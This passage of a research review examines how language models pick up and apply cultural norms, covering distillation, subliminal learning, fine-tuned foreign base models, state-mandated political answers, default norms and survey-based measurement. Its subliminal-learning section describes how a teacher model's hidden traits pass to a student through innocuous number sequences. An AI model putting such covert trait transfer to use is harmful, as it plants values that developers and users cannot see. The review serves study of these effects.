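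Neither study measured the norms in a model's advice. A model that uses Japan as its example of table manners does not necessarily apply Japanese manners when advising a user in Peru, and a stereotype about lazy Italians is not a norm about who should choose a spouse. There is fairly good evidence, at least in English, that fine-tuning narrows the range of places a model mentions. It plausibly narrows the range of norms too, but these studies did not test that.

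### What a student model takes from its teacher

In distillation, one model, called the student, is trained on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Norms can pass openly from teacher to student. If a teacher writes 10,000 replies to people with family problems, anyone who reads the replies can see which norms its advice follows.

Norms can also pass from one model to another through answers that contain no value judgments. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's answers to sets of 5,000 questions about ordinary tasks. None of the data contained an opinion about any demographic group. The students still moved towards the teacher's preferences about such groups in every combination of teacher, task and student, though the strength of the effect varied. A developer who uses a foreign model only to label data may therefore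 import some of its values.

A student can also end up more biased than a comparable model. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared ordinary instruction-trained models with students of a teacher that reasons step by step before answering. On harmless prompts, the students produced stereotypes 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for the ordinary models. The comparison cannot show whether the students copied the teacher's stereotypes or picked them up from the new style of reasoning.

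One strange case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student sometimes becomes far more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, although cats never appeared in its training data.

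*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights. Their theory suggests an explanation. A teacher that prefers cats is the original model with its weights shifted slightly in some direction. A student that starts from the same original and learns to imitate the teacher's numbers will tend to shift in the same direction, so it picks up the preference for cats too. In a model with unrelated weights, a shift in that direction has no particular connection to cats. On this account, traits pass this way mainly when teacher and student share a base model.

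Later work disputes how strict the condition is and how robust the effect is. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between base models that differed in starting weights, training corpus, size and design. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) still describes the effect as most consistent when both models derive from the same model, but cites evidence that it can occur between models that don't if the prompts cover a wide range of subjects.

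Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, but disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student model mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the test opened with the same standing instruction as its training, and in 13 per cent when the test had no instruction, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model. They could not check whether the same holds for OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

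For cultural norms, hidden transfer through unrelated data probably matters less than direct training on another model's advice. The traits in these experiments are mostly preferences, such as a favourite animal, tree or band. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that traits related to the teacher's can also become more likely in the student. If norms behave the same way, a student might inherit a cluster of related attitudes. Even without this effect, a student trained on another model's advice is likely to give similar advice.

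Some distillation is accidental. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the Chinese developer DeepSeek as saying that it put no synthetic data into the pretraining of its V3 base model, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. Other distillation may be deliberate and covert. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee is arguing for measures against Chinese developers, so its account is partisan. If it is even partly right, though, labeling a model "Chinese" or "American" is a poor way to identify where its norms come from.

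### Building on another country's model

Many companies and governments don't pretrain their own model. Instead, they download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and fine-tune it for local use. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues at the China Media Project, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 39 per cent of the base models behind new fine-tuned models on the sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025.

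One of their cases is NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia. The Malaysian company Zetrix AI built it on DeepSeek's V3 with DeepSeek's help, and presents it as an alternative to both Western and Chinese models. In some ways the adaptation worked. When asked in Malay or Indonesian about the two countries' positions on LGBT rights, NurAI urged LGBT people to "turn towards Allah", while its English answer stressed their suffering. Its makers changed the norm on purpose, and in some languages more than others.

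NurAI's answers about China still reflected its base model. It gave a balanced answer to an English question about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", but when the researchers misspelled "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. In Malay, it called support for Taiwan's democracy contrary to an "Islamic perspective" that recognises the One-China principle. That answer presents a Chinese government position as a religious one, and a user in Kuala Lumpur would have little reason to suspect its origin.

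Abeja, a Japanese company that has received grants from Japan's economy ministry, builds on Qwen2.5. When the researchers asked its model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations next to the Chinese government's denials. One reply described the model as a product of Alibaba Cloud and "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". A Qwen3-based model backed by Singapore's government repeated propaganda in some languages but not in others.

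Colville and colleagues asked each question three times and judged the replies themselves. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for the report. Their examples show that fine-tuning can leave a base model's answers in place, but not how often this happens. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, tested more recent models and found that some companies' fine-tuned versions of Qwen gave pro-China answers less often than the originals, although the original answers could still resurface.

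Abeja and Zetrix did not hide their base models, but a company often could. The licences of many Chinese open models do not require a product to name the model it is built on, and disclosure rules for modified models have gaps. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. A hospital or school can therefore be two or three steps removed from the developer whose choices shaped the model's answers, and know only the company that supplied the product.

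American base models carry defaults in the same way. Meta's Llama was the most downloaded open family on Hugging Face until Qwen overtook it in 2025, and many older products are built on it. In tests by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, the finished chat version of Llama turned to the United States and Japan much more often than the base version did, so a company that builds on the chat version starts with that tendency. When Colville and colleagues asked the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in English about organising protests across borders, without naming a country, its answer gave the requirements of Chinese law. A model makes the same kind of mistake when it gives "911" as the emergency number to a Spanish speaker in Madrid. The Chinese example attracts more attention because it is political, but a wrong emergency number could do more harm to an individual user.

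### Answers that a state requires

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models. It reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

In December 2025, CAISI published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. This time the score was the average percentage of party talking points the model agreed with, which was about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic. The test used a larger set of questions than the one for DeepSeek, so the results are not comparable. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost but did not score narratives.

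CAISI is not a neutral party. President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement of the DeepSeek results calls them "adversary AI". In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Politics may also have affected the timing. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but the test counts only Chinese narratives, so a model full of unexamined American assumptions could still get a perfect score.

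Tests from outside the US government had broadly similar results. In October 2026, Ozerov, of the testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of political questions about China to Chinese, American and other models. Chinese models took the Chinese government's side more often in Chinese than in English, as Kimi had in CAISI's test. Most of the recent Chinese models seldom refused to answer, and often endorsed the official position instead. There were exceptions, such as GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Ozerov's definition of a pro-China answer also has a viewpoint built in, since it includes answers that are positive about the Chinese government "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective".

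These scores combine answers that the state requires with answers that have other causes, and the two call for different remedies. Besides the 2023 directive, *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by Human Rights in China, describes keyword filters that enforce political orthodoxy. Human Rights in China is an advocacy group, but Colville and colleagues observed something similar when they used Kimi on Moonshot's own website. On some questions, the model began to answer from international sources, then stopped and showed a refusal. They connect this to a filter for "illegal and harmful information" that Moonshot had registered with the Chinese internet regulator. Such a filter is deliberate and sits outside the model's weights.

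Ozerov found that most American models were also more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, though the difference was much smaller than for Chinese models. American developers are not under Chinese orders to favour Beijing, so a more likely cause is the text available in Chinese, much of which comes from state-controlled media. The models may also infer from the language who is asking and adapt to that audience. In support of this, some models gave more favourable answers when Ozerov told them they were working for a company in mainland China.

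*Inside the Black Box* (2026), a news summary of a study by Stanford and Princeton researchers, reports that DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22 per cent of the time, against at most 10 per cent for the non-Chinese models. It argues that censorship in Chinese models must be partly deliberate because it persists when users write in English. That persistence is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can carry what it learned from Chinese text over into English. A change between versions is better evidence. Colville and colleagues found that Qwen3 refused questions its predecessor Qwen2.5 had answered, including in English. The web probably did not change that much between the two versions, so a decision by the developer is the more likely explanation.

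An answer can also be deliberate at one company and accidental at another. Alibaba has to follow Chinese rules, whereas Abeja has no such duty in Japan and probably never wanted its model to repeat Beijing's positions. Sometimes it is hard to tell whether an answer is deliberate. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5, asking about abuses in prisons the country had run in Yemen. The model gave the facts in English, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable and noted that the Emirati government denied any wrongdoing, in terms the researchers recognised from Chinese official statements. The answers alone don't show whether the university trained the model to protect its own government or the model learned from Qwen to defer to governments in general.

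## How a model chooses a norm when the user names no place

Many questions about customs don't name a place. A model will usually answer anyway, and its training largely determines which norm the answer follows. Suppose a user asks what the host of a birthday party should do with a wrapped present from a guest. Hosts in Indonesia usually set a present aside to open later, while many hosts elsewhere open it at once. This example comes from *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), which studies how models handle questions that leave out the place.

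### A mixture of contexts

One way to think about this is as a weighted average over the places the question might concern:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_c p(c | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, c)

Here p(x | y) means the probability of x given y, c is a context, such as a country or a community, and Σ_c means the sum over all contexts. The weight p(c | prompt) is how probable context c is, given only the prompt. The last term, p(answer | prompt, c), is how probable the answer would be if the context were certain. Miao and colleagues use the same formula to describe how an ideal assistant would adapt to a user's background. The formula is a way of thinking about a model, which need not contain a list of countries with a weight for each.

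Suppose the question about the present fits three contexts, with weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Hosts open the present at once in the first context, set it aside in the second, and refuse it once before accepting it in the third. If each context has only one norm, each answer is as probable as its context. A model that always gives the most likely answer will then tell every user that the host should open the present at once.

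The alternative is to draw answers at random according to their probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are squared to give 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. The third norm started with a probability of one in ten but appears in only about one answer in 46, so a minority norm in the data can be almost absent from the output. Real models draw a word or part of a word at a time, so the exact figures hold only if the answers differ in a single word, but longer answers usually shift in the same direction. Fine-tuning may add to the effect where it concentrates a model's mentions on a few countries, although it also tends to make models list more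 answers per question.

Miao and colleagues searched a public collection of web text and found 113 million mentions of "USD" and 58 million of all the other currencies in their study combined, so the dollar had about two thirds of the mentions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every price in dollars when it had no clue to the user's country and was set to pick its most likely answer. But word counts do not always predict the default. Imperial units had about 70 per cent of the mentions for speed, yet the models mostly defaulted to metric ones.

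The weights do not simply follow population either. Mor-Lan and colleagues put 44 questions, such as when the tax year ends, to 32 models in 12 languages. In languages other than English, 50 per cent of the models' answers included the American answer, although it matched the correct local answer in only 26 per cent of cases. Often the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, which did little harm, but in 6.5 per cent of responses the American answer replaced the local one.

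Among countries that share a language, the more populous ones tended to be better represented. On a scale where 1 means fair representation, a country with ten times the population scored only 0.19 higher on average. Honduras, Bolivia and El Salvador were still under-represented in Spanish. The American default was weakest for questions about leisure and culture, at 7 percentage points above the expected rate, so results for phone numbers and tax years may not apply to norms.

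In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Google's small Gemma 2 9B model creative-writing prompts that named no place. They compared the model's internal activity for each answer with its typical activity for text about each of 22 countries. The closest match was the United States for 33 per cent of answers and the United Kingdom for 27 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent per country under an even split. Egypt was the only African country on the list, so the method could not detect answers that leaned towards Nigeria or Kenya.

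### Missing norms and unapplied norms

A model may give the wrong default because it lacks the local norm. The local answer then stays improbable even when the model is certain of the local context. Or the model may have the norm but not apply it unasked, usually because it gives the local context too little weight when the prompt names no place.

The same distinction is easier to see with facts. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. By contrast, *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes models that mistook orange bags in a photograph of a rural Korean road for road safety markers or wasp traps, though Korean drivers know them as sandbags for winter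 snow.

These failures need different remedies. GPT-4o already has the fact about Japanese pumpkins, so it needs a cue, or training in applying what it has learned. Mentioning Korea will not help a model that has never learned what the bags are for. Someone has to add the information to its training or to the prompt. A developer who mistakes an unapplied norm for a missing one may pay for data the model does not need.

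Arif and colleagues tried to separate the two. They used a model to turn the country profiles of the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference site, into 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. Three other models then wrote advice from prompts that contained different amounts of information. The table shows the percentage of answers that fitted the documented norm, as scored by two judge models.

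| Information added to the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| True norm | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and true norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Naming the country raised Qwen's share of fitting answers by 23 points, a rough measure of the norms it had but did not apply. Stating the norm as well added another 21 points. For Llama, the smallest model, the gains were 15 and 34 points, so it probably lacked more of the norms. But the second gain overstates what the models lack. When the prompt gave the country and a value at stake, such as avoiding offence, but not the expected behaviour, the share of fitting answers was 8 to 13 points higher than with the country alone. This suggests the models already had some norms that the country's name did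 not bring out.

Veselovsky and colleagues found a similar gap in questions with one American and one local answer. When the only clue to the country was the question's language (Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali), Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer 55 to 62 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. That rose to 86 to 91 per cent when the prompt stated the country. The largest gap they reported, 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali, may partly reflect the model's weak Bengali, because it compares an English question that states the country with a Bengali question that does not.

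The researchers also got local answers without naming the country, using a technique called steering. They recorded the model's internal state with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", averaged the difference over many questions, and added that average to the model's state as it wrote. The share of local answers rose to between 67 and 78 per cent. An adjustment computed only from questions about personal names also worked on questions about cities, so it apparently changed the context in which the model answered and not just single facts.

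Khanuja and colleagues found that the effect of steering depends on the country. For Thailand, judge models preferred the steered answer in 19 of 25 comparisons with an answer from a prompt that named the country, and preferred the other answer in 3. For Egypt, the steered answer won 5 and lost 11. Steering combined with naming Egypt won 13 and lost 5, so the model had relevant knowledge of Egypt that it did not reliably use with steering alone.

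### English inside the model

If a model converted every question into English before answering, that could explain why American or British norms turn up in its answers in other languages. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), the first well-known test of this idea, used Llama 2, whose training corpus was 89.7 per cent English. The researchers gave the model tasks such as translating the French word "fleur" into Chinese. Llama 2 processes text in successive layers, and a final step turns the last layer's output into word probabilities. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which applies that final step to the intermediate layers.

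In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40. English words such as "flower" then dominated until layer 70, and Chinese words dominated only in the last ten. The researchers proposed that the model works with concepts closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They did not conclude that it translates into English. Their tests covered only single words, and the logit lens misses much of the model's internal state.

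Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, tested whole sentences and four newer models. As the models wrote Mandarin, the researchers checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers. It did for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2, 69 per cent in Mixtral, 55 per cent in Llama 3.1 and 41 per cent in Aya 23, which had trained on the most languages. English equivalents generally appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words. Steering a sentence towards a topic also worked best with adjustments computed from English text, even when the output was in another language.

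Later work makes the English detour less certain. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, used several methods to read the same internal states in up to 12 models. The logit lens found the most English. A version with a correction for each layer mostly found the language of the task, and so did a method that compares the internal state with typical states for each language. Highly multilingual models showed less English. The corrected version may hide some English because it is trained to predict the final output, and none of the methods can be checked against a known right answer. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation. The claim that models think in English is therefore too strong, though English words are often easy to read out of the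 middle layers of models trained mostly on English.

Processing a question through English also doesn't show that a model applies the norms of an English-speaking country. It could still advise an Indonesian host to set the present aside. Arif and colleagues came closer to testing norms by measuring how far a model's internal state moved when the prompt named each country. Naming the United States moved it least in all three models, including Qwen, which is Chinese. Country names that moved the state further also tended to improve the advice more, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. This is fairly direct evidence that the models start from American norms, at least for questions in English.

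### What changes the default

The language of a prompt can make a model favour the norms of places where people speak that language. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, gave five models 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health and business, none specific to a culture, in six languages. They translated the answers into English and had another model label their cultural context. Most labels matched the language of the question. This effect looks stronger than the one Veselovsky and colleagues found, perhaps because a passing local reference can be enough for a label, while the test by Veselovsky and colleagues required the model to choose the local answer.

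Switching language can also lower the quality of a model's answers. In Jain and Chopra's test, answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scored worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same model produced stereotypes at different rates in English and Swahili. *x1* (2026) found that when models reasoned in a language associated with a culture before answering questions about it, they recalled fewer facts, but more of those facts were correct.

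A stated location is a more precise cue than a language. When no location was given, the models that Arif and colleagues tested gave fitting advice 22 to 26 points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the country cut that lead to 7 to 9 points. In tests by Veselovsky and colleagues, even a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly narrowed the gap. Comparing answers with and without such cues can serve as a diagnostic test.

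But stating a location does not always make a model follow that place's norms. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers. The user with the arranged marriage had also written "I am from India", but all three models still leaned towards "follow your heart".

A deployer can state the user's location in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) points out that location data can set the cultural frame in this way without user input. A bank in Jakarta, for example, could state once that its customers live in Indonesia. This should work much like a location in the user's own message, but it can lead the model to apply the wrong norms to migrants and tourists, who may not know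 that the instruction exists.

Many products also search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the prompt. These passages can supply a missing norm, which a location cannot. But as the table shows, all three models gave fewer fitting answers with a false norm than with no information. The models often had the right norm but did not use it. When Arif and colleagues blocked the false norm inside Llama and Gemma, the share of fitting answers returned to roughly its level when the models were given only the country.

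The researchers conclude that models accept a stated norm because of how the prompt presents it, not because it is true. Including an outdated guide to local manners in a prompt could therefore make a model's advice worse. Further training on examples with false norms raised the share of fitting answers to between 85 and 93 per cent when the prompt contained a false norm, even for countries outside the training examples. This training also slightly reduced the models' use of true norms.

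### When a country cue brings out a stereotype

Naming a country may not settle which norm applies, because people within a country differ. As in the 60, 30 and 10 per cent example, a model that has correctly identified India may still give every Indian user the norm it associates most strongly with India.

Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts. Naming the country in the prompt made the stories more alike in all five models. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. A judge model also rated the stories as more stereotypical. Steering, which adjusts the model's internal state, kept more of the variety and produced stories that the judge rated as less stereotypical than those from prompts that named the country. However, no readers from the countries concerned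 rated the stories, and deployers cannot steer a closed model this way because they cannot access its internal state. *YaPO* (2026) warns that steering with simple averages can harm long answers, and reports better results with trained adjustments.

The wording of answers can also reveal a stereotype. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) cites a study in which models used the word "traditional" far more often for non-Western cultures than for Western ones. Tests can reward such generalisations. In the benchmark by Arif and colleagues, the appropriate advice for Thailand is to point out a colleague's errors indirectly, so a model that gives this advice to every Thai user scores well, even if some work in offices where people prefer blunt criticism.

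## How mismatch is measured and what it does to users

Many researchers measure mismatch by putting opinion survey questions to a model and comparing its answers with a population's, because surveys record how many people gave each answer. This captures disagreement within a country, which a benchmark that accepts only one answer per country cannot do.

### Comparing a model with a survey

Researchers usually take their questions from the World Values Survey, whose seventh round covered about 94,000 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. They ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. Some also tell the model to answer as a person from a certain country, with a certain age and level of education.

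When the options have an order, such as from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", a common measure of the gap is the Wasserstein distance:

W(P, Q) = Σ_k |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|

P stands for the population's answers and Q for the model's. F(k) is the share of answers at option k or below. The sum runs over every option except the last, where F(k) is always 100 per cent for both.

Suppose a population's answers to a four-option question split as in the table, while a model always chooses option three.

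| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (%) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Population, cumulative (%) | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Model, cumulative (%) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.8. This is also the average number of steps people would have to move to match the model, since 10 per cent would move two steps and 60 per cent would move one. Researchers usually divide this total by the largest possible distance, which is 3 with four options, so this model would score 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) traces the use of this measure for opinions to a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, who compared nine models with American opinion polls.

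Comparing averages would not reveal this mismatch. The population's average answer is 3, the same as the model's, although 70 per cent of people chose a different option.

A model with a distance of zero may still not give users what they need. It could get there by giving each answer as often as people in the country do, regardless of who was asking, and its answers would then often be wrong for the individual user.

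In 2024, Tao and colleagues made the best-known early comparison by asking five of OpenAI's GPT models ten survey questions on subjects such as trust, abortion, national pride and the importance of God. They placed the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which plots each country's average answers on two axes, one from survival to self-expression and the other from traditional to secular values. All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as someone from a given country brought their answers closer to its survey results for 71 to 81 per cent of countries. Rathore notes that this could also make the match worse where the model's default answers were already close.

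### Does a model share the values of its developer's country?

Tao and colleagues attributed their result to the training data. If a developer's data make a model resemble the developer's country, a Chinese model should match Chinese respondents better than American ones. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested this with Google's Gemma 3 12B, the Polish model Bielik 11B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. They divided survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which the survey round did not cover. For each group, each model answered 100 times as a member of that group, rating how important God was in their life from 1 to 10. The table shows the average distances between the models' answers and the respondents', where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

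| Model | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

The pattern differed by model and country, but no model was closest to the population of its own country. The distance between Qwen and Chinese respondents is the largest in the table. Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8, while 52 per cent of Chinese respondents answered 1. The researchers suspect that raters in post-training preferred moderately religious answers because those seemed more respectful, but did not test this.

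The rows of the table can be misleading because some populations are easier to match than others. Suppose half of a population choose the first of four options and half choose the last. A model that always gives the same answer will be 1.5 away from them, whichever option it picks. Suppose that in another population, 90 per cent choose option one and the rest choose option two. A model that always picks option one is 0.1 away from them, and one that always picks option two is 0.9 away. Either model scores better on the second population, even if it has no information about either population.

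Chinese answers were bunched in this way, whereas American answers were spread out, with 39 per cent of people choosing 10 and a smaller cluster choosing 1. Czolgowski and Iyasele therefore attribute Bielik's and Gemma's low scores for China to the distribution of answers, not to cultural fit. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes a related problem. The models tested gave similar answers for every country, close to the middle of the scale, so a country with middling views would look well represented.

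Comparing models on the same population avoids most of this difficulty. In that comparison, Bielik was the closest of the three for every country, so its good result for Slovakia is weak evidence of a home advantage. Gemma's distance of 0.199 for China is doubtful. The researchers describe Gemma as answering 7 for nearly every group, while the Chinese average was 2.8. A distance cannot be smaller than the gap between the two averages, so constant answers of 7 would give about 0.47 or more.

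The study used only one question, and Qwen was much smaller than the other two models. Every prompt also named a country, so the study tested how well models imitate people, not which norms they apply by default.

The researchers then tried to reduce the mismatch by fine-tuning Bielik on other survey answers from the five groups it had matched worst, all of them American. Its distance from those groups fell by 17 per cent, but its distance from Chinese groups rose by 50 per cent, and its five worst matches were now all Chinese. The average change across all the groups outside the training was small enough to be due to chance, so anyone who looked only at that average would have missed this shift. The same method made Qwen a worse match even for most of the Chinese groups the training was meant to help.

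Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, came closer to testing defaults. They repeated Tao and colleagues' test on 12 models from several countries, using a prompt that told each model to answer as a human being but named no nationality. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including four from China, fell in its self-expression half. The researchers asked only in English, so the Chinese models might have landed elsewhere if asked in Chinese.

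Origin matters more when the subject is politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without hinting that they were studying opinions. In a new conversation, each model rated how favourable its own description was. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

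That comparison mixes the effects of origin and language. Differences between Arab, Chinese, Russian and Western models remained when the researchers averaged over languages, although not all the models supported the same languages. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with progressive causes, and Alibaba's Qwen seemed more oriented to an international audience than Baidu's model.

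The study's title attributes the differences to the models' creators, but Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most developers had disclosed too little about how they built their models. A developer may have chosen a political position or trained the model on text that already contained it.

The results on politics and religion are compatible. Chinese regulators require certain political answers, but nothing suggests that they want Qwen to exaggerate how religious Chinese people are. The studies also differ in method, since Buyl and colleagues compared models with each other, while Czolgowski and Iyasele compared them with populations. A Chinese and an American model can differ in the direction their origins suggest while both remain far from the views of people in their own countries. Knowing that a model is Chinese therefore helps predict how it will describe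 a dissident, but is much less useful for predicting its assumptions about religion or family life.

### How reliable are the scores?

A mismatch score means little if the model's answers depend on how researchers lay out the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time. They changed only the order of the options and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

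Khan and colleagues' most striking example concerns an earlier study that concluded GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. That study made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they offered four options with no midpoint, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

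They also tested whether a model's fit with a country on a few issues predicts its fit on others. They had models answer a survey on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and attitudes to hierarchy, on behalf of people in 65 countries, then grouped the countries by similarity. Groupings based on one or two dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so a few dimensions are a weak basis for broad conclusions, whether the answers come from people or models.

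Khan and colleagues tried to make models answer like people from a given country. Even with optimised prompts, the average distance between the models' answers and those of the 15 countries was 1.9 times the average distance between the countries' own answers. Part of this gap may come from the method. The human figures appear to be national averages, which tend to fall near the middle of the scale, whereas a model had to pick a single option. An individual person's answers would also be far from most national averages.

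Khan and colleagues do not regard such tests as fundamentally invalid, and accept that they may work in narrow cases. They recommend that researchers commit to a method before they see the results. Another response is to measure the noise and report it with the score, as Nguyen and Ahmad did. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first measures how much a model's answers vary when researchers repeat the same prompt, the second how much they vary across 30 wordings of the instructions, and the third how much average answers vary between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42 per cent). Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units on the cultural map, as far as some countries are from each other.

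The general lean towards self-expression still appeared in a much more varied set of models than Tao and colleagues had tested. It is therefore fairly safe to claim that most models lean towards self-expression when asked in English, but not that one model is closer to Sweden than to Canada.

The 42 per cent figure is also easy to misread, because it compares noise with the differences between models. If all models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio would be high even if that answer were far from what most Egyptians think. A high ratio means that researchers cannot reliably tell the models apart, though they may still be able to distinguish a model's answers from a population's.

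Refusals also leave gaps in the results. Llama 3.1 8B gave no answer to the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, gave none to the one on national pride. These questions are among those that best distinguish countries on the map. Surveys therefore reveal less about models that developers have trained more heavily to avoid controversial opinions.

Another way to reduce the effect of wording is to collect many varied answers. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute asked models to imagine surveying several random people on a topic and to write their replies. They never named a country, so the language of the prompt was the only clue to it. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with real survey results.

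In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to local opinion; in Danish, three were, and in Portuguese, none were. Among OpenAI's models, those with better Dutch fit local values less well. This suggests that developers cannot rely on improving a model's general ability in a language to remove a mismatch. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on questions from local sources in 11 language groups and reports a similar problem with cultural knowledge.

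The consistency of a model's answers was a better predictor of their fit with a country's opinions than the model's command of the language. Part of that link is probably statistical, since answers that vary between attempts cannot closely match any country's opinions. The best fit was only about 0.4, on a scale where 1 would mean the model ranked topics by popularity exactly as the population did.

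### Tests closer to use

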